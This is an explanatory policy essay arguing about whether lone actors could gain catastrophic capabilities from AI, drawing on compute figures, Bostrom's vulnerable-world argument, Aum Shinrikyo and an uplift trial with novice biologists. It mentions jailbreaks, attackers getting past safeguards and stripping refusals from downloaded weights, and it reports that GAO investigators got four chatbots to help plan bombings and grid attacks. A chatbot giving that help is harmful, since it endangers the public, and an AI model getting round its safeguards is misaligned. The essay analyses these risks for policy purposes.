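# Low-resourced actors, dangerous AI capabilities and the case for controlling who builds frontier models

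## Terms, actors and the argument in outline

A recurring question in AI policy is whether one determined person with a grievance could get hold of an AI system able to cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic or the failure of a country's power supply. The systems at issue are general-purpose chatbots and newer "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Almost a billion people use them for work and study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The worry is about the few who might want to do enormous damage but have so far lacked the skill.

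People who share this worry have suggested many remedies, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to developing better protective equipment. Yet their proposals very often end in rules for a few large AI developers rather than for the potential attackers. This is mostly because training a leading model is an industrial undertaking, while using one may take only a computer and an internet connection. The few developers are therefore easy to find, unlike the many possible attackers, most of whom are unknown. In a statement from the Bennett School (2024), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, the researcher Haydn Belfield said that governing models only at the point of use could be "like chasing shadows".

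### Training, running and releasing a model

Developers make today's general-purpose models by deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The program is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength. To train a language model, the developer has it predict the next word or part of a word in a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the strengths slightly to improve later predictions, repeating this over enormous quantities of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and to decline some of them. The final strengths are the model's *weights*, which are stored as a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

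Running a model (engineers call this *inference*) means loading the weights into a computer's memory and calculating a response to each request. Both training and running consume *compute*, which here means the amount of calculation, although people in the field also use the word for the chips that perform it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model whose training passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations every second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips, perfectly coordinated, would need about twelve days.

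Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, takes far more hardware than running it. Training may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI work), which is why it happens in data centres. The finished model can then run on a cluster of only a few GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Barnett adds that the sharp distinction between training and running a model is a feature of how AI is currently built and could blur. This has begun to happen, because newer "reasoning" models do better when they use more compute on each answer, so someone who runs a model on a small budget may not get its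 best performance.

A *hosted model* is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Users send it requests over the internet, through servers that the developer or another provider runs. The provider can filter the traffic, close an account or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but the framework treats publication as irreversible.

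The choice also determines which *safeguards* remain in force. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and developers layer them because they expect any single one to fail sometimes. Some are part of the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as account monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's classifiers for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. The outer layers exist only where a provider operates them, so someone who downloads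 the weights gets the model without classifiers or monitoring, and can also retrain it to weaken the refusals.

A *dangerous capability* here means something a model can do that would let its user, or the model itself, cause mass casualties or very large damage. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential case for regulating developers, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give examples: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. They define frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them yet, because the precautions they want would have to begin before test results are available. They leave out narrow scientific tools, which they think call for more targeted rules. This exclusion matters because a specialised model can be powerful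 and still take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the GPT-4 figure.

### Who counts as low-resourced

A low-resourced actor is an individual or small group without the money, staff, hardware or expertise of a company or a state. Money is the easiest of these to measure, but an actor may lack some of them and not others. A graduate student in biology may be poor but highly skilled, for example, while a wealthy person may lack expertise. Money can buy or rent hardware directly, but expertise is harder to buy, especially for someone who has to hide the purpose of the work.

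Time can only partly make up for a lack of other resources. A patient person can use it to learn some missing skills, but running one chip for three centuries is no substitute for having ten thousand chips. Patience is also limited, and Amodei expects that producing a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months even with an AI system explaining each stage.

Three reference actors make the comparisons concrete.

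- The *lone individual* has a few thousand dollars, a home computer, whatever skills they happen to possess, and spare time.
- The *small group* has a few hundred thousand dollars, perhaps one or two technically able members, and enough money to rent serious hardware for a while.
- The *laboratory* has billions of dollars, its own or contracted data centres, and a large staff of specialists.

Pilz and colleagues similarly sort actors by how much they can spend on training. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier, secondary actors spend significant sums without trying to lead, and compute-limited actors include individuals, small collaborations and academics. The small group falls near the border between the last two classes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million,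 a low reading of that phrase, is 40,000 times the budget of an individual with $5,000 and nearly 700 times that of a group with $300,000.

### Three senses of "obtaining"

An actor can obtain a dangerous capability in at least two ways besides building it, so those ratios don't settle the matter. An actor who has no hope of building the capability may find one of the other ways easy.

*Building the model* means training it oneself, which takes chips, data and engineering ability. Pilz and colleagues stress that access to a great deal of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are technically hard to carry out. The cost of reaching any given level of performance falls over time, so which actors can reach it depends on the date.

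*Running a model that someone else built* requires a copy of the weights and enough hardware to load them. The copy may come from an open release or from theft. Pilz and colleagues associate theft with sophisticated actors such as competitors, states and major terrorist groups, so in practice a lone individual would need a published copy or one that a thief has passed on. Tse and colleagues hold that the largest open models still demand substantial compute and expertise, and that the risk of misuse at the frontier therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Barnett describes the same hardware as only a few GPUs. Both descriptions can be right, since a handful of data-centre chips is a trivial expense for a laboratory but a serious one for a person with a few thousand dollars.

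*Getting a hosted model to help* takes little more than an account, because the developer supplies the hardware. The obstacle is the developer's safeguards. The user has to find wording that gets past them (a *jailbreak*) or make requests that each look innocent on their own.

The opportunities to intervene depend on how an actor gets access to a model. Chip suppliers and governments can obstruct someone who wants to build one. A company that hosts a model can act against a user at any point if it notices the misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights has one real opportunity to intervene, before release.

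### The argument as numbered premises

The case for controlling who builds frontier models, outlined below, combines these points. Its parts come from different authors, few of whom would accept all of it.

1. Some people would cause mass harm if they had the means.
2. Capable AI gives such people means that they lack.
3. They cannot train such a model themselves.
4. They can use one once others have trained it, and nobody can undo its spread.
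5. Training such a model needs resources that are scarce and that outsiders can observe.
6. A limit on training can last, and it costs less than the alternatives.

**Conclusion:** governments should control who builds frontier models, and on what conditions.

The first two premises are about people. Amodei builds on a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technologies that would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Large-scale killing requires both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a career to lose, whereas the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill usually lacks the training. He fears that an AI system could change this pattern by raising the loner to the expert's level of ability. This help is called *uplift*, meaning how much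 more a person achieves with a model than with the means they would otherwise have. Premise 2 is a claim about uplift. It is stronger than the claim that a model can provide dangerous facts, since the person might have found those facts elsewhere.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on the different senses of obtaining. Premise 3 rules out building. Premise 4 leaves the other two routes open and adds that *proliferation*, the spread of a capability to more actors, cannot be reversed. Published weights are almost impossible to recall because the files are so easy to copy. Barnett extends the point to unreleased models. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy survived. If he is right, a rule that covered only release would come too late, and the time to act is before training.

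The fifth premise concerns chips. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, calls the assumptions behind it "Big Compute". The first is that capable models need huge data centres, so few actors can build them and regulators have few to watch. The second is that the compute a developer plans to use gives a rough forecast of what the model will be able to do. The third is that chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects, made by few manufacturers. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024), published in *Time* magazine, concludes that governments can control access to the chips that the most advanced models require. Kembery warns that the assumptions may stop holding as models become smaller, easier to hide and more widely available.

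His warning bears on premise 6, which contains two claims. The first is that a limit on training will keep working even as training gets cheaper. The second compares limiting training with other responses. Barnett judges it "far less costly" to avoid training dangerous models than to contain them afterwards, because containment would mean monitoring even the small clusters that could run them. A full comparison would also include defences against the attacks themselves and the benefits society loses by restricting a useful technology.

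The conclusion changes if one of the premises is false. If premise 3 were false, and a small group could train a dangerous model in a rented data centre, controls on the large laboratories would not stop the people they were meant to stop. If premise 4 were false, because every dangerous model stayed hosted, secure against theft and behind safeguards that worked, rules about hosting and security might be enough, and who trained the models would matter much less.

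"Control" also covers a range of policies. Amodei, who gives one of the fullest statements of the first two premises, asks in the same essay for transparency laws first and narrower rules as evidence builds up. Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them, while Barnett wants governments to keep open the option of prohibiting training above a set amount of compute. Besides preventing misuse, Barnett wants to restrain models that could speed up AI research and so help produce dangerous successors, even if nobody intended harm.

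## How many people would cause mass harm if they could

Premise 1, that some people would cause mass harm if they had the means, is hard to deny, since a few have already tried. But the case for controlling AI developers also depends on how many such people there are and how often one of them would try and succeed. If there were only a dozen in the world, the police might be able to find them all. If there are thousands, and nobody knows who most of them are, then everyone else is safe mainly because these people lack the means.

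### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than good policy, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

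Bostrom's main example is based on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. The bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

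In this imaginary history, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", the countermeasures all fail. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the people it shut out would start guessing why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. Confiscating glass and batteries would take too long, because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. They could do this even if the bombs were no more powerful than real ones, because far more people would be able to make them.

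Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

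A technology can require more effort than the glass-and-battery bomb and still be a black ball if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such teams could each build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

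Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offers no data for this figure, only the general observation that human character is so diverse that somebody will choose almost any action, however self-defeating. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) reason similarly in *Existential Terrorism* and conclude that "at least a handful" of people want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's figure comes from a discussion of destroying cities, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict, but the large gap between them suggests how little anyone knows about the true number.

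Bostrom considers four possible responses:

- restrict technological development
- change people's motives
- create extremely effective preventive policing
- create effective global governance

He expects little from changing motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual would, he estimates, cut the risk from individuals by only 5 or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many willing people a future black ball would require. One might be enough, or it might take hundreds if each could destroy only a single city. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the supply of willing people then changes the outcome only in a narrow band of cases. (A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of a range spanning three powers and a twentieth of a range spanning six.)

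Restricting technology is the response closest to controls on AI developers, and Bostrom's view of it is mixed. He says stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it worked. But he favours slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, mostly to buy time. He also thinks restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. So a lot depends on whether the means of getting a dangerous AI model are scarce, like enriched uranium, or common, like glass. The means of training one currently look scarce, but published weights are much easier to get.

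For a general defence against individuals, Bostrom turns to policing, with surveillance intrusive enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of trying and succeeding in any given year. The chance that one particular person does not do it is 1 − p. If the people act independently, the chance that none of them does it is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore:

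1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Here is what this gives for a million people with the means.

| Yearly chance per person (p) | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% | 69 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 690 |

Changing p alone moves the result from near-certain disaster within the decade to a risk that many people would tolerate. When the yearly risk is small, it is roughly N times p, so an estimate of p that is a hundred times too high makes the estimated risk about a hundred times too high.

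Nobody has measured p, which depends on what share of the people with the means want mass death, how many of those would act on the wish, and how many would succeed. Bostrom's guess helps a little with the share. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and each such person has a 10% chance per year of trying and succeeding, then p for people picked at random is 1 in 10 million. If the chance is 0.1%, which is no more absurd an assumption than 10%, p is 1 in a billion.

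The ten-year risk can be high even when p is uncertain. Someone who considered 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion equally likely should put the risk at 32%, the average of the 63% and 1% risks that those values imply. Almost all of that 32% comes from the higher value of p, so evidence that ruled it out would be very useful.

The formula also holds only if the actors are independent, and real people are not. Attackers copy each other, and Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack in his imaginary history would give many more people the idea. Defences can have the opposite effect, since a failed attempt may alert the police to others like it, and a new vaccine lowers every attacker's chance of success at once. A group whose members must all cooperate is closer to one actor than to several.

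Accidents belong in the calculation too, even though premise 1 is about intent. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have access to a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 99%.

### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos published a model of the same form in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He wanted to know how long civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. In his model, E people or organisations are able to end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>, and the risk reaches 50% after about 0.7/(E × P) years. With E at 1 million and P at 1 in a billion, that is about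 700 years, which matches the last row of the table.

Sotos's main addition is an attempt to estimate E realistically. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.5 million named authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written five or more papers. He treats them as people who might be able to exploit some future discovery. He doesn't claim that they could end civilisation now, and he accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. E should count only those who could obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

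He has no comparable source for P, so he chooses values, and the result depends heavily on which he chooses. With 180,000 people, his formula gives an even chance of surviving about 39 years if P is 1 in 10 million, but about 3,900 years if P is 1 in a billion. His headline estimate for human civilisation, a median survival time of decades to centuries, is therefore only as reliable as his guesses about psychology. A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal calls for close scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims of catastrophic risk. His estimate warrants that scrutiny, as would any attempt to dismiss the problem using the bottom row of the table.

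Two of Sotos's other points hold up better. One is that an uneven spread of risk is worse than an even one with the same average. Suppose a million people have an average yearly chance of 1 in a million of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 63% if they all have the same chance, but 100% if one person is certain to act and succeed and the rest pose no risk. The other is that growth in E, the number of capable people, shortens the timescale. He calculates that growth of 1% a year cuts a median of 600 years to about 190.

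The models' results also depend on how they define "catastrophe". Sotos's model stops at the first attack because he assumes any attack ends civilisation. He describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which 10 billion people each have a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The average time to extinction in that model is 8,000 years, because Cooper counts humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people are left.

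### Who would want mass death

Nobody can estimate p directly, so researchers have tried to work out what sort of person would want to cause mass harm. Torres argues that most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because their goals require people to be alive afterwards. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, and the Islamic State wanted Muslim control of the Middle East.

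The people left over, on Torres's account, include:

- apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved
- extreme environmentalists who see human extinction as the way to save other life
- negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering, and who might conclude that it would end if nobody were alive to suffer
- "idiosyncratic" individuals, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die

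Kallenborn and Ackerman propose a similar list of ideologies but note that no violent group has yet explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Environmentalism, however, did motivate a radical group called RISE, which wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries.

A later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023), separates people's goals from their motives. Someone might aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war or cause extinction, and could have various reasons for any of these. The distinction matters for premise 1 because mass harm is a much lower bar than extinction. A group with ordinary political aims would gain nothing from human extinction, but it might still want to kill 50,000 people in an enemy's capital. Counting only people who want to end the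 world would leave out many who could do terrible damage.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also distinguish between individuals and groups. An individual can come to want to kill everyone for personal reasons, such as despair or trauma that turns into hatred of people in general (they compare it to murder-suicide on a vast scale). Members of a group have to share that wish, which usually takes an ideology, and few ideologies call for mass death. They also think harm on this scale is much harder to cause alone than with several people, so the need for collaborators has been a real protection.

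None of this work estimates how many such people there are. Records of past attacks don't help much, because people who lack the means may never try. Declared intentions overstate the number, because many people write about things they would never do. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no evidence has emerged that he could make one.

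### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative case because it had the will, a lot of money and some expertise. Bleek, a nonproliferation researcher, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive discovered outside a state. The cult started as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first said that he and his followers would avert an apocalypse. He later decided they should hasten it, apparently after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes.

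The cult spent millions more on weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly biological agents, including in Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves were unharmed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous agent. He adds that even with one, it would probably have failed at one of several later steps.

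Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study relied on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek likewise stresses *tacit knowledge*, or skill that people gain by practising rather than by reading. The programme's head had little tacit knowledge of working with bacteria.

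Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. This was a small fraction of the harm the cult wanted to cause. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude from the wider record that the ambition of such groups has vastly exceeded their ability, and they consider terrorists extremely unlikely to end civilisation in the near to medium term.

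But Aum kept trying after every failure, so a low chance of success per attempt understates the danger from a group that has years to work. The authorities also missed a chance to notice when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the releases. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

If the official account is right, someone with far more skill sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The US Justice Department found that Bruce Ivins planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to an official statement reposted by the legal-research site beSpacific. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the finding.

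On this account, Ivins had the training and practical experience that Aum lacked, but he killed far fewer people than an epidemic would. He may not have been trying to kill as many as possible, since the letters went to news organisations and Congress. If so, the case is evidence that a skilled individual can carry out a biological attack, but weak evidence about how many skilled individuals want mass death.

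### Does the record make premise 1 unimportant?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think p is tiny. Attackers mostly choose simple means. Breivik wrote about anthrax and then killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's and the 2001 letters. That is very few if thousands of people would like to do this.

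But people may choose simple means because the alternatives are so hard. Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside its biological programme and came to rely on them as the biological work failed. Bostrom points to malicious hacking, where cheap and easy tools have attracted people motivated by ideology, money or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city's computers. Still, the few past attempts were made when success was very unlikely, and more people may try if that changes.

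Wanting revenge is also very different from wanting mass death. Most grievances have a target, such as an employer, a former partner or a particular community, and a weapon that kills at random is a poor way of reaching it. This probably removes most angry people from the count, but not all of them, because the target can expand. Aum began by killing a member who wanted to leave. It then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son, and within a few years it was attacking the general public. Bleek finds that the cult moved from individual to mass killing with surprisingly little hesitation. Asahara's apocalyptic beliefs surely contributed to this, and a lone person with an ordinary grudge might never make that move.

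The sceptic's best point is Amodei's observation that the same person rarely has both the skill and the wish to kill on this scale. Ivins is an exception, though a disputed one, and a single case among all the world's biologists is compatible with a very small p.

Capable AI could also undermine this, as Amodei fears. If a model can supply the missing skill, N grows, and the newcomers will differ from the people already in the group. The years of study needed to become a trained biologist probably filter out most people who want to kill. Newcomers who need only a computer would bypass that filter, so the average p could rise along with N. A model might also replace some of the collaborators an attacker would otherwise need to recruit, and the scarcity of murderous ideologies would then offer less protection.

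Premise 1 is true, but only in a weak form. Some people would cause mass harm if they could, and there are probably more of them than the two known biological cases suggest, but nobody can say whether there are dozens or thousands. Even dozens are worrying if mass harm becomes easy enough to cause. Aum's failure shows how hard that condition is to meet, because the cult had money, persistence and some scientific education but still lacked the practical skill that a model would have to provide.

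## What AI adds to a person with few resources

According to premise 2, capable AI gives people like Aum Shinrikyo's scientists the means they lack. This is true only if such people get further with a model than they would with libraries, search engines, video tutorials and internet forums.

### Help compared with what

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked four popular chatbots to help plan attacks. They asked two about a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits,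 said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander looked at one of the designs and confirmed it would detonate.

The GAO called the plans largely viable, but it didn't measure uplift, because no second team tried to make the same plans with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was one of the four, raised this objection. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. It is also unclear how much of each plan came from a chatbot, since the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience. The chatbots made some errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date on which no event was scheduled.

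Cybernews reported that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. If so, the investigators found that the chatbots save time, which is different from giving an attacker a new ability. Saving time still matters, because an attacker who needs less time is less likely to give up or be noticed by the police. But a patient attacker could manage without the saving. An analyst at Moonshot, an organisation that works against extremism, told the German broadcaster DW that many discussions had focused on the harder question of whether AI supplies information that a person "would be unable to obtain otherwise".

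The simplest measure of uplift is the share of people who succeed with a model divided by the share who succeed without one. This ratio can mislead when almost everybody fails. If success rises from 1 person in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the ratio is 5, but 9,995 people still fail. Whether the four extra successes matter depends on how many people try and how much damage each success can do.

### Advice and substitution

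A model can give *advice* that the user then has to carry out, or it can do the work itself (*substitution*). In Walsh's travel example, a chatbot can plan a holiday, whereas an AI agent could one day book it. He also pointed out that the AI can't go to the shop for you.

Advice is of limited use to someone without practical skill. Suppose a beginner is growing cells in a dish and the cells keep dying. To get help from a chatbot, the beginner has to know which details of the problem to describe. The answer may be wrong, or right for a different problem, and it takes some experience to tell. Even if the answer is right, the beginner has to carry it out with untrained hands. The model can explain all of this, but each stage depends partly on the tacit knowledge that Aum's scientists lacked.

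A user needs less skill when the model does the work than when it only gives advice. An AI agent attacking a computer network types a command, reads the result and tries something else if the command failed. The user doesn't need to know how to do any of the steps the agent performs. Lack of skill therefore matters much less for attacks that happen entirely on computers than for attacks that involve growing, mixing or building something. This could change if someone connected a capable model to machines that handle laboratory samples, but at present most of the worry about biological weapons is about the advice a model could give.

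### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Claims about AI advice have often gone beyond what studies have measured. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, wrote that a cheap model running on local hardware would be "the perfect assistant" for a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction. Part of their evidence was a much more modest finding by OpenAI in 2023, that GPT-4 could shorten the time people spent finding obscure public information and making it understandable to non-experts. Other early studies, including work by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, mostly had people look up information or write plans, so they couldn't show what happens when a beginner does laboratory work.

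Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

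The staff gave no scientific instruction. They told participants what each task should achieve and left them to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Each participant worked alone, with up to 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without participants having to get past safeguards. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

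The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The percentages in the first row represent four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

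A result like this leaves open whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, then between about 1.6% and 17% might succeed with AI. It's therefore very unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but they could have doubled or halved the number who succeed.

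The trial was so imprecise because far fewer people completed the core tasks than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With the low rates that occurred, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

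The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They designed this analysis after the main result was in, which is a reason to trust it less. But it is probably the best single estimate available of what those AI models added, and it suggests that the models helped a little.

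The same statistical model puts the ratio for finishing all three core tasks at only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas three independent tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of 2.9. This may be because the sequence includes assembling DNA, where AI was least useful, and a person who can't get past one step gains nothing from doing the others faster. To assemble DNA, participants needed an AI model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong.

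AI's help was easier to see on other measures. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those without it. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 steps. That could matter with more time, since someone who gets further in eight weeks is more likely to finish in sixteen.

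Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know which questions to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, in which case an expert would gain more from the same model.

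The least reassuring result is that more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells with neither AI nor a teacher. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Aum's scientists worked in the early 1990s, without online video, so their failures may overstate how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives today, at least for the easier techniques.

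How much a ratio of 1.42 matters depends on the risk it multiplies. In the earlier arithmetic, a million people who each had a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe produced a yearly risk of 9.5%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, the risk would be about 13%, and at 2.62 it would be about 23%. If each person's chance started at 1 in a billion, the same multipliers would only raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.14% or 0.26%. Nobody has measured that starting chance, so the same uplift could be alarming or negligible.

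The tasks also fell far short of an attack. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would need to set one up and buy supplies without attracting attention. The participants never had to combine the tasks, and nothing they did resembled making or releasing a weapon. However, a real attacker could spend years on the work, study at home (which the trial's rules forbade) and use better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

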